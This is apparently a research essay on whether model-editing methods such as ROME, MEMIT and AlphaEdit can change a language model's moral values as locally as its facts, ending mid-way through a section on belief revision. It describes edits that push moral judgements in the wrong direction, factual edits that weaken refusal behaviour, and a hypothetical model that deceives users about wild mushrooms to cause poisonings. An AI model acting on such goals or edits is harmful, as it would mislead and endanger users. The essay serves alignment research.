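# Can a language model's values be edited as locally as its facts?

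## What it means to edit a fact or a value, and for the edit to be local

Model editing means changing one part of a trained language model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. Researchers developed it for facts, because models go out of date, repeat mistakes and retain information that should be private, and retraining a large model for every correction is too expensive. Some have since applied the same tools to moral judgements and to behaviour. An edit can change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or its prompt.

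In the best-known factual edit, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a small set of weights in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026), a benchmark for moral edits, includes a similar edit that changes "confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "confessing to a mistake demonstrates self-incrimination". Both tests deliberately use new answers to which the model initially assigns a low probability, because any editing method would look good if the new answer were already likely.

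### The form of an edit and the three usual tests

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, giving $(s, r, o^*)$. To find out which object the model associates with $s$ and $r$, they turn the pair into a prompt, such as "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", and look at how the model continues. Ripa and Davies use the same form, with an action, a verb and a judgement in place of the subject, relation and object.

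The triple form fits the moral edit less well than it seems to, because it imposes a replacement that the content does not call for. A tower stands in only one city, so Rome has to replace Paris. But an act can demonstrate several things at once: a person who confesses may both show accountability and incriminate himself. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) addresses this difference for facts. When a relation allows many objects, as "sibling" does, a new fact is added and the old ones remain. By that rule, the moral edit should add "self-incrimination" and keep "accountability".

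*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of a successful edit. The edited model $f^*$ must give the new answer to the edited prompt and its equivalents, and must respond to every unrelated input $x$ as the original model $f$ did, so that $f^*(x) = f(x)$. This definition leads to three tests. Reliability is the share of edited prompts to which the model gives the new answer. Generalization is the same share over rewordings of those prompts. Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts to which the model answers exactly as it did before. *LOKI* (2026) and *ROSE* (2026) present newer editing methods and still score them on these three tests. Meng and colleagues use a harder version of the locality test. They take neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, such as the Louvre when the old answer is Paris, and check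 that the edited model still assigns the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

Rewording is a problem for the moral versions of the tests. If an edit turns "cheating demonstrates dishonesty" into "cheating demonstrates resourcefulness", Ripa and Davies test it on "cheating exemplifies", which is a plain rewording, and on "bending the rules during an exam", which is not quite one, because many people condemn cheating but tolerate bending the rules. A generalization score for a moral edit therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about which acts are alike.

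Locality is hard to measure even for facts. Many tests compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from a dataset, although locality is defined by comparison with the model's own answer before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 of these test questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B. Its answers agreed with the dataset on about a third of them, and within that third it reproduced the exact reference wording about 0.5% of the time, so under the strictest scoring even an unedited model fails almost completely. Liu and colleagues propose measuring the distance $d(f(q), f^*(q))$ between the model's outputs on a question $q$ before and after the edit. This needs no reference answer and detects small shifts as well as large ones.

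### Four things an edit to a value might aim at

A value, or normative commitment, is a model's stable tendency to judge, rank or choose based on some consideration, such as keeping promises. Someone trying to change a value could target at least four different things.

The value judgement most like a fact is a judgement on one case, such as that a bookkeeper acted well when she reported her own error to a client. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, call this kind of edit "judgment-as-target" and write it as a triple whose subject is the behaviour and whose object is the verdict. The confession edit is somewhat broader, because "confessing to a mistake" covers many different acts.

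A ranking of two considerations fits poorly into a triple because it consists of two terms and an order between them. Suppose a model puts honesty before loyalty when a colleague wants an error covered up, and the editor wants to reverse that order. The natural data for this edit are pairs of answers with the better one marked.

A general principle applies to an open-ended set of cases. Ripa and Davies give the example of "be honest", which on a deontological reading (one that judges acts by rules) makes every lie wrong regardless of its consequences. Editing the principle means changing every verdict that depends on it.

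A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, whether or not the model would state it as a principle. For example, a coding assistant may tend to report its own failed tests without being asked. Huang and colleagues also define "behavior-as-target" edits, in which the subject of the triple is a scenario and the object is what the model does in it, but one scenario is only a sample of a disposition. What a model professes is not enough to measure its disposition, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records both how strongly the model's answers express a trait and what the model chooses. One such choice is how much money it gives away in the Dictator Game, where one player alone decides how to split a sum.

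Whether a change counts as damage depends on the edit's target. Suppose that after an edit the model starts to approve of white lies about birthday presents. This is damage if the editor meant to change only the verdict on the bookkeeper, but an intended effect if the editor meant to change the principle of honesty. The same training sentence could serve either purpose, so a locality score for a value means little until the experimenter has specified the target.

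### The means of editing

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and adjusts some or all of its weights. Narrow fine-tuning uses examples of one restricted kind of behaviour. Low-rank adapters, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), are small matrices added to the model's layers and trained while the original weights stay frozen. Preference training uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, does this without reinforcement learning. Direct weight editing calculates the change to the weights instead of training the model to produce it. For example, ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, rewrites a single matrix in a layer where the model recalls the fact.

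The two remaining methods do not change the weights. In-context editing places the new item in the prompt before the question, as *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Researchers usually obtain this direction by contrasting texts with and without a trait such as sycophancy, but *VSPO* (2026) warns that it may encode several traits at once.

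### Three things called "local"

An edit has parameter locality if it changes only a small part of the model's weights or activations. It has behavioural locality if it leaves all behaviour outside its target unchanged. It is a minimal change if it alters only what is needed to incorporate the new fact or value consistently. Writers on editing easily confuse these properties, but an edit can have one without another.

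An edit can be confined to a small part of the network and still change many of the model's other answers. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, the model gave the new answer every time, but it kept the right answer on only 10.3% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects. With ROME, which also changes only one layer, the model gave the new answer on 99.9% of the edited prompts and the right answer on 78.9% of the neighbouring ones, compared with 83.0% before any edit. In-context editing changes no weights, but Yao and colleagues measured its locality with GPT-J at 59% on one set of questions and 36% on another. They suggest that the added prompt also affects answers to unrelated questions.

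Behavioural locality has a different weakness, because an edit that satisfied it fully could leave the model contradicting itself. Huang and colleagues require that $f^*(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ outside the set that expresses the edited subject and relation. The Eiffel Tower edit concerns the city, so "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" falls outside that set because it is about another relation. A perfectly local edit would therefore leave the answer at France, and the model would hold both that the tower stands in Rome and that it stands in France.

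A consistent edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome has to change the tower's country to Italy and the directions for a visitor from Berlin. In the demonstration by Meng and colleagues, the edited model did treat the trip from Berlin as one to Rome. Other answers have to stay the same. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses the same example in its guide for raters, where the tower keeps its completion date and the Champ de Mars, the park at its foot, stays in Paris. The time zone also has to stay the same, but only because Paris and Rome both keep Central European Time. If the edit had moved the tower to London, the time zone would have had to change too. A list of topics therefore can't determine which answers should change, and someone has to work out each one from the new fact and the model's other knowledge.

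Cohen and colleagues define an edit's ripple effects as the facts that a model must add, alter or delete to reflect the world after the edit, and its severity as the number of those facts. Moving Rome to France would be a high-severity edit, because facts such as the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in the city would also have to change. A side effect, or spillover, is an unwanted change that does not follow from the edit. For example, when Meng and colleagues used an older editing method called MEND to make GPT-2 XL say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also assigned medicine to Robert Millikan, another physicist. The definition in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this distinction between ripple effects and side effects. It requires answers that logically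 depend on the edited fact to be consistent with it, and only answers that rest on unrelated knowledge to stay identical.

Some changes are hard to classify as consequences of an edit or as side effects. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced the Paris-to-Rome edit through a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular ideas. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared. A statement that the tower stands on Italian soil would follow from the edit, but a statement that an emperor built it would not.

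Minimal change is the sense of "local" that fits all this, because it requires the ripple effects and rules out the side effects. Theories of belief revision define it with exact postulates. Editing methods use a constraint that only loosely resembles it. ROME picks the new matrix $\hat{W}$ that keeps $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$ as small as possible subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, where $K$ and $V$ stand for the associations already in the layer and the pair $(k_*, v_*)$ for the new one. This limits how much the edit disturbs stored associations, but the formula doesn't represent which facts imply which.

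Even the full requirement may not determine a single result. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The tower edit likewise leaves open whether Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome or somebody moved it there later, and the history of the 1889 Paris exhibition depends on the answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from statistics, that many different models fit the same edit examples but disagree on distant questions, and that the editing algorithm's built-in biases determine which one the editor gets.

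An atlas supplies most of the facts needed to work out what else should change after the tower edit. Rome is in Italy, so the tower should now be in Italy too. There is no comparable reference for the confession edit. Perhaps a model that treats a confession only as self-incrimination should also advise people to keep quiet, or value apologies less, or perhaps it should do neither. The answer depends on what connects one value to another. Until that is settled, one observer may count a change as a ripple effect while another counts the same change as a side effect.

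Expectations about editing values differ accordingly. Huang and colleagues and Ripa and Davies both credit model editing with "surgical precision" and hope to extend it from facts to morals. Formal theories of belief and preference change suggest that staying consistent can require changes well beyond the edited item, and how far those changes spread depends on whether values depend on one another. Other researchers doubt that models have settled values to edit. Experiments complicate all three positions, because even factual edits often fall short of the standard for a local edit, and training on one narrow behaviour has sometimes changed a model's behaviour more broadly.

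## The case that values can be edited precisely

The case for editing a model's moral judgements starts from work on editing its facts. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers learned to calculate a weight change that gives a model a new fact, and then to protect the rest of the model's knowledge from that change. If a model stores moral judgements in much the same way as facts, the same calculation should work on both.

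### How direct weight editing works

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes each token of a text (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers. It keeps a vector called the hidden state for each token. In each layer, the attention part adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, and the feed-forward part adds the result of a computation on that token alone. The feed-forward part's first matrix and a simple nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a vector $k$, and its second matrix $W$ turns $k$ into $Wk$, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

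Meng and colleagues treated this second matrix as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and $Wk$ is what the layer has stored under that key. Computer scientists call the stored item a "value", a term unrelated to moral values.

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and in the second they added noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run, then measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15,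 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, writes to this memory in three steps. It first computes the subject's key $k_*$, by running the name through the model after a set of short random texts and averaging the keys that result. It then searches for a vector $v_*$ that would make the model complete the prompt with the new object if the layer returned it. A penalty in this search keeps the model's continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was, so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

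$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$W$ is the original matrix and $\hat{W}$ the edited one. $C = KK^{\top}$ summarises the keys already in use, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between what the layer should return for the subject and what it returns now. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$, the output that encodes the new fact.

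By the same formula, the layer's output for any other key $k$ changes by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. A key with no overlap keeps its old output, and a key that resembles the subject's gets part of the change. The edit's locality is therefore a matter of degree. An edit also works in only one direction, because the memory is indexed by subject. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

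ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same objective, except that ROME requires the new association to come out exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. MEMIT's change to a layer is

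$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, $R$ the differences between the desired and current outputs, and $C_0$ a weighted estimate of the old keys' covariance. A larger $C_0$ protects old content more and fits the new facts less closely. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change much. After 10,000 edits GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions barely moved, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the two figures were 21.0% and 0.9%.

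MEMIT still trades old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off. They take the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which those keys have practically no component. A projection matrix $P$ then confines the edit to these directions, which mathematicians call the null space. Since $\Delta P K_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

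and the layer returns what it did before for every protected key, however large the edit. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, against 65.7% with MEMIT.

This guarantee applies only to the sampled keys, and "practically no component" is a numerical cut-off. The share of correct answers on neighbouring subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, although MEMIT did worse, at 51.6%. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, however, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time, which is roughly chance. The method also failed on two newer model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers have a different structure. After about 5,000 purely factual edits, Llama 3 8B even became much worse at a normative behaviour, telling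 requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

A further difficulty is that the projection protects everything in the sample, including facts that ought to change, so someone has to choose what the sample contains. Suppose it includes the fact that the Champ de Mars is home to the Eiffel Tower. After an edit moves the tower to Rome, the layer will still return its old output for the Champ de Mars.

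### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, edits generalized best in the layers that tracing identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers.

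Hase and colleagues found that tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at every layer they tried except the last, even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere in the network. On other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation.

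They still see value in tracing, which revealed that feed-forward layers are important at the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best. But tracing shows where information passes during recall, and an editor needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. They suggest that these places can differ because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

An editor may be able to change a model's verdict on lying without first finding where the model stores it, which would make values easier to edit. But a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the verdict separately from its other moral judgements, even though the comparison to surgery suggests that it did.

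### Why the method might carry over to morals

Ripa and Davies, and Huang and colleagues, both observe that a moral judgement can be written as a triple, just like a fact, so a method for editing facts might also work on values. ROME's formula doesn't depend on what the triple is about. It needs a key, which can come from the phrase "confessing to a mistake" just as it can from "Eiffel Tower", and a vector that makes the desired next word likely. Ripa and Davies ran ROME on moral edits with very little adaptation. They took the key from the last token of the action phrase and used the default layer, without causal tracing.

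The practical argument for editing rests on a comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of shaping a model's values. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Ripa and Davies point out that every change of moral standard requires new feedback and an updated reward model. The reward also mixes many values together, so a developer can't adjust one of them separately. An edit needs one triple and little computation, so a developer could keep one base model and adapt it to different communities, or revise a single judgement when norms change. Huang and colleagues add that RLHF is too coarse for fine distinctions between cases, although their own experiments also produced broad moral shifts.

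Developers might also want moral edits even if factual ones worked perfectly. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a forum essay, imagines developers who scramble every fact a chatbot has about poisonous mushrooms to stop it from helping people find them. A model that aimed to cause poisonings could still exaggerate the health benefits of wild mushrooms and tell users that foraging is safe. It could also relearn the facts from a document a user pasted in. Removing facts leaves the goal in place, and the essay concludes that researchers should learn to edit goals and actions.

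Ripa and Davies deliberately edit values in the wrong direction, for example by changing a model's judgement of cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They reason that current models already give fairly ethical answers, so a method that can move a model away from those answers should also be able to make the smaller corrections developers would want. This is plausible for the strength of an edit but less convincing for its precision, because a method strong enough to overturn one judgement may also change related ones.

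The weakest step is the assumption that models recall moral judgements as they recall facts about a named subject. Meng and colleagues warned that they had not investigated other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or numerical ones. A model can recall the tower's location from its name, but its judgement about confessing may depend on who confesses, to whom and what they stand to lose, and the model may work it out anew each time.

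Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, offer evidence that does not rely on this assumption. They edit activations instead of weights to shift the balance between two kinds of moral reasoning, deontology and utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being). They look for layers in which the same attention components carry information about both frameworks but feed different units for each in the next feed-forward part. At these branch points, they block the signal from the shared components to the unwanted framework's units and leave those units' other inputs alone.

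For finer control, Yuan and colleagues extract a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$ from the hidden states at each branch point. The user chooses weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ that sum to one, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The method then makes the smallest change to the hidden state $h$ that brings its position along the two directions into the chosen ratio:

$$\Delta h = \frac{\tfrac{1}{c}\log(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a^{\top}h}{\|a\|^2}\,a, \qquad a = d - u$$

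where $c$ is a scaling constant. Like ROME, this is a least change subject to an exact demand, only now the demand concerns a balance of considerations. On 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, three models with six to seven billion parameters followed the chosen weights reliably and largely kept their general abilities.

The measurements, however, are narrower than the aim. One checks whether an answer names utilitarianism or deontology, and the other compares the probabilities of the two words after the phrase "From a". A model could learn to name a different framework and still give the same advice, although Yuan and colleagues report that human raters also found the method effective.

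### Changing what a promise is worth

Ji (2026) provides the clearest demonstration of a precise value edit in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, because Ji measures choices and states in advance which ones should change. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model directly reading and writing another network's weights from a plain-language description, without gradient descent. Ji asks whether such edits could change how a model weighs a commitment against the number of people who benefit.

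In Ji's scenarios a community group can run only one of two workshops. One might serve four people and keep a promise, while the other would serve seven people to whom the group promised nothing. In the second of two experiments, the model has two parts. A small transformer reads the descriptions and works out how many people each workshop would help and whether the group has made no promise, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge. A separate readout then gives each workshop the score

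$$n + w$$

and chooses the higher one. Here $n$ is the number of people helped and $w$ the weight of the commitment, which is zero if there is none. Ji fitted the readout to examples in which the stronger commitment always wins, and the weights came out at about 12.04 for a promise and 24.07 for a pledge. A promise was therefore worth about twelve extra people. The larger workshop in the tests never helped more than six extra people, so benefits could not outweigh a commitment unless the model misread the description.

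Ji then set the weight of a promise to 2.5 and the weight of a pledge to 4.5. When the other workshop has no commitment attached, the model should now keep a promise if that workshop would help one or two more people and break it if the difference is three or more. It should keep a pledge up to a difference of four and break it at five. In one recorded run, the edited model kept a promise to three people when the alternative would help five, but broke it when the alternative would help six. It kept a pledge to three people when the alternative would help six, but broke it when the alternative would help eight.

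The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model did what the column describes. Ji presented every case twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and counted it only if the model chose the same workshop both times.

| | Promise kept, gap 1–2 | Promise broken, gap 3–6 | Pledge kept, gap 1–4 | Pledge broken, gap 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Promise weight changed | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
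| Both weights changed | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Factual answer used as the choice | 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Random change of equal size | 56.7 | 47.5 | 97.9 | 6.7 |

Changing the promise weight alone moved every targeted promise case and left the pledge scores unchanged. Changing both weights also moved 83.3% of the targeted pledge cases. The remaining failures were reading errors. The descriptions included a room number as a distraction, and in all 32 wrong responses the model had inferred the wrong number of people. The model kept small-gap commitments at the same rate as before. Its factual accuracy also stayed the same, at 98.6% for which workshop has the stronger commitment and 95.4% for which helps more people. These factual scores could hardly have changed, since the edit did not touch the part of the model that reads the descriptions.

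### An edit that passed by answering another question

The table has a fourth row because in Ji's first experiment a much cruder edit looked like a complete success. That experiment used a small network with a three-way switch that set the question to which workshop the group should choose, which one keeps the promise, or which one helps more people. Each setting of the switch adds its own column of weights to the first layer. The edit copied the "helps more people" column over the "should choose" column. After that, when asked for a recommendation, the model instead computed which workshop helps more people, a factual question about numbers.

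The edit passed the obvious test. Before it, the 12 trained models never chose to help the larger group over keeping a promise, and afterwards they always did. Their accuracy stayed at 100% both on factual questions and in cases where keeping the promise also helped more people. Random edits of the same size changed only 0.28% of choices. From these numbers alone, an experimenter could easily conclude that the edit had taught the models to put benefits first.

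Ji then rescored the same answers against a more demanding policy, which keeps the promise when the other workshop helps one or two more people and breaks it at three or more. The edited models were right in every case where the difference was three or more and wrong in every case where it was smaller. The promise had dropped out of the computation, so the models were no longer weighing it against the benefits. The original test could not detect this because the larger group was the right answer in all of its conflict cases, so a model that ignored promises would score the same as one that weighed benefits heavily. Ji had not designed the edit for the harder policy and did the rescoring afterwards, so the result counts against the test more than the edit.

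In the second experiment, the same shortcut matched the two-weight edit on all the large-gap cases, at 100% and 83.3%, and the two differed only on the small-gap cases. A test of an edited value therefore needs cases in which the old consideration should still win. For example, an edit meant to make a model give promises less weight should be tested on some promises that the model should still keep.

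### How far the demonstration reaches

The trade-off in Ji's second model was explicit. Ji trained the model to extract commitments and numbers as separate quantities, and the readout combined them with one weight for each kind of commitment. Editing the trade-off only required changing two numbers whose meaning was already known. The fitted readout was the same in all six versions of the model, even though they processed the text differently. A general language model has no parameter known to set how much weight a promise gets.

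An earlier pilot by Ji used an ordinary network of the same small scale, with no weight reserved for promises. One large gradient step towards choosing the bigger group changed 97.9% of the conflict choices, but the model's accuracy at telling which group was bigger fell from 100% to 85.2%. When Ji instead moved the weights far enough towards a second copy that had already learned to favour bigger groups, every conflict choice changed and no other score fell. But finding that direction required training the desired model first, which defeats the purpose of editing. Several smaller gradient steps might do better than the single step Ji tried.

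Ji also tried three times to train models that read whole prompts and could learn both the old policy and the new one. None reached the required 90% on every measure, so Ji did not edit them.

It is also unclear whether a language model could find the right weights by itself. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports that a model raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights, but warns that such an edit may come from search rather than understanding. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, finds that models can write small control networks from scratch but cannot yet repair existing networks precisely enough to avoid serious collateral damage.

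The other limit would remain even if every model's weights were as easy to read as those in Ji's. The new weights of 2.5 and 4.5 differ by exactly two, so a pledge to help three people now scores 7.5, the same as a promise to help five. Whenever a promise would help two more people than a competing pledge, the options tied and the model picked whichever workshop came first. Its choice therefore depended on the order of the options in 36 cases, which lowered its overall consistency from 98.1% to 96.8%.

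A pledge weight of 4.6 would have avoided the ties, but not a larger change in how promises compare with pledges. Before the edit, a promise had to help about twelve more people than a pledge to beat it. Afterwards, three more were enough. The targets covered only how promises and pledges each compare with no commitment, but because the rule adds $n$ and $w$, those two comparisons also determine how promises compare with pledges. To keep the old distance with the promise at 2.5, Ji would have had to set the pledge at 14.53, and the pledge would then no longer have lost to an option with no commitment that helped five more people. Each weight enters every comparison that involves its kind of commitment, so with ten kinds, changing one weight would alter ten comparisons, nine with the other kinds and one with no commitment.

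## Belief revision: change as little as consistency allows

When Ji changed what a promise was worth, the comparison between promises and pledges changed too. To decide whether that was a ripple effect or a side effect, we need a rule for how much an edit should change. The usual rule for beliefs is to accept the new belief and change the others only as much as consistency requires. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) gave the standard formal theory, called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change*. Two of them had earlier studied changes in legal codes.

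### Belief sets and the operations on them

In AGM, a set $K$ of sentences represents what an agent believes. $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ stands for everything that follows logically from a set $A$. $K$ is a belief set if $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, which means that it already contains all of its own consequences. An agent can change a belief set in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence $p$ and removes nothing, so that $K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$.
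- Contraction, written $K \div p$, removes $p$ and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. It does not add the negation $\neg p$.
- Revision, written $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Expansion is safe only when $p$ is compatible with the old beliefs. If $K$ contains $\neg p$, adding $p$ produces a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the agent would end up believing everything. Revision avoids this by giving up $\neg p$ first and adding $p$ afterwards. This two-step recipe is the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

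$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Most model edits are intended as revision. Removing private information from a model is closer to contraction, because no new claim has to replace it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) uses the same distinction to study what models do when a prompt withdraws the evidence for a belief.

AGM has six basic postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
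|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K * p = \mathrm{Cn}(K * p)$ | The new set contains all of its own consequences. |
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | The agent accepts the new belief. |
| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and $p$ together. |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | If $p$ does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
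| Consistency | $K * p$ is consistent if $p$ is | The result contains no contradiction unless $p$ itself is one. |
| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K * p = K * q$ | Logically equivalent inputs have the same result. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls success, the requirement that an agent always accept the new belief, the most controversial of the six postulates, because an agent may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept from anyone. In a variant called screened revision, the agent accepts a new belief only if it is consistent with a protected core. A developer who edits a model's weights usually wants the model to accept every edit. But *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* points out that a public chatbot should sometimes resist new beliefs, since users will try to talk it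 into falsehoods.

### Moving the Space Needle out of the United States

Suppose a model holds these three beliefs:

- $s$: The Space Needle is in Seattle.
- $u$: Seattle is in the United States.
- $t$: If the Space Needle is in Seattle and Seattle is in the United States, then the Space Needle is in the United States.

The third belief applies a general rule, that location carries over from part to whole, to this case. Together the three imply $n$, that the Space Needle is in the United States. The model must now accept $\neg n$. It can't keep all three old beliefs, but giving up any one of them is enough:

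| Give up | Keep | What then follows |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $u$ and $t$ | The Space Needle is not in Seattle. |
| $u$ | $s$ and $t$ | Seattle is not in the United States. |
| $t$ | $s$ and $u$ | The Space Needle stands in an American city but not in the United States. |

In every row the model ends up denying the belief it gave up, because the other two and $\neg n$ together imply the denial.

All three outcomes satisfy the postulates. The first, $\mathrm{Cn}(\{u, t, \neg n\})$, contains its own consequences, so closure holds, and it contains $\neg n$, so success holds. It is consistent, because the Space Needle could stand in Toronto while Seattle stayed where it is. Inclusion holds because the old beliefs contradict $\neg n$, so $K + \neg n$ contains every sentence. Vacuity doesn't apply, since it concerns only new beliefs that are consistent with the old ones. Extensionality holds as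 long as the model reaches the same outcome however the new belief is worded. The other two outcomes pass for the same reasons.

The six postulates also allow far worse outcomes. When a new belief contradicts the old ones, the agent may settle on any non-empty set of the possible situations in which the new belief is true. The sentences $s$, $u$ and $n$ can be true or false in eight combinations, and $n$ is false in four of them. Four situations have 15 non-empty subsets, so the postulates allow 15 revisions of this tiny belief set. One of them keeps only $\neg n$ and its consequences. In a larger belief set, the same kind of revision would also erase the belief that Shakespeare wrote Hamlet.

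Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, concludes that AGM does not enforce minimal change at all, although its supporters constantly say that it does. Comparing what revisions remove and add doesn't identify a smallest change either, because Rott proves that any two different ways of accepting a contradicting belief each change something that the other leaves alone. For example, a model that gives up only $s$ has to drop "the Space Needle is in Seattle if and only if Seattle is in the United States", which it believed because it believed both halves. A model that gives up both $s$ and $u$ can keep that sentence, even though giving up both looks more wasteful.

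One could object that nobody cares about that sentence. Logicians make this objection precise with a belief base, a set $A$ that lists only the beliefs an agent holds independently, not those derived from other beliefs. A derived belief stays only as long as the base supports it. For the base $\{s, u, t\}$, the largest subsets that don't imply $n$ are exactly the three pairs in the table. Contraction on a base also satisfies a postulate called relevance, which lets the agent drop a belief only if it helps to imply the one being removed. The belief about Hamlet doesn't help to imply that the Space Needle is in the United States, so it stays.

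This keeps minimal change workable, but it requires knowing what is in the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob no longer does, and both have revised correctly. Two language models could likewise give the same answers to both questions before an edit and rightly give different ones after it, so those answers alone don't determine what a minimal edit should change.

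### What gives way first

Partial meet contraction, the main construction of Alchourrón and colleagues, chooses among the ways out. It begins with the remainders, which are the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$. A selection function $\gamma$ picks the best of these, and the agent keeps what they have in common:

$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \bot p)$$

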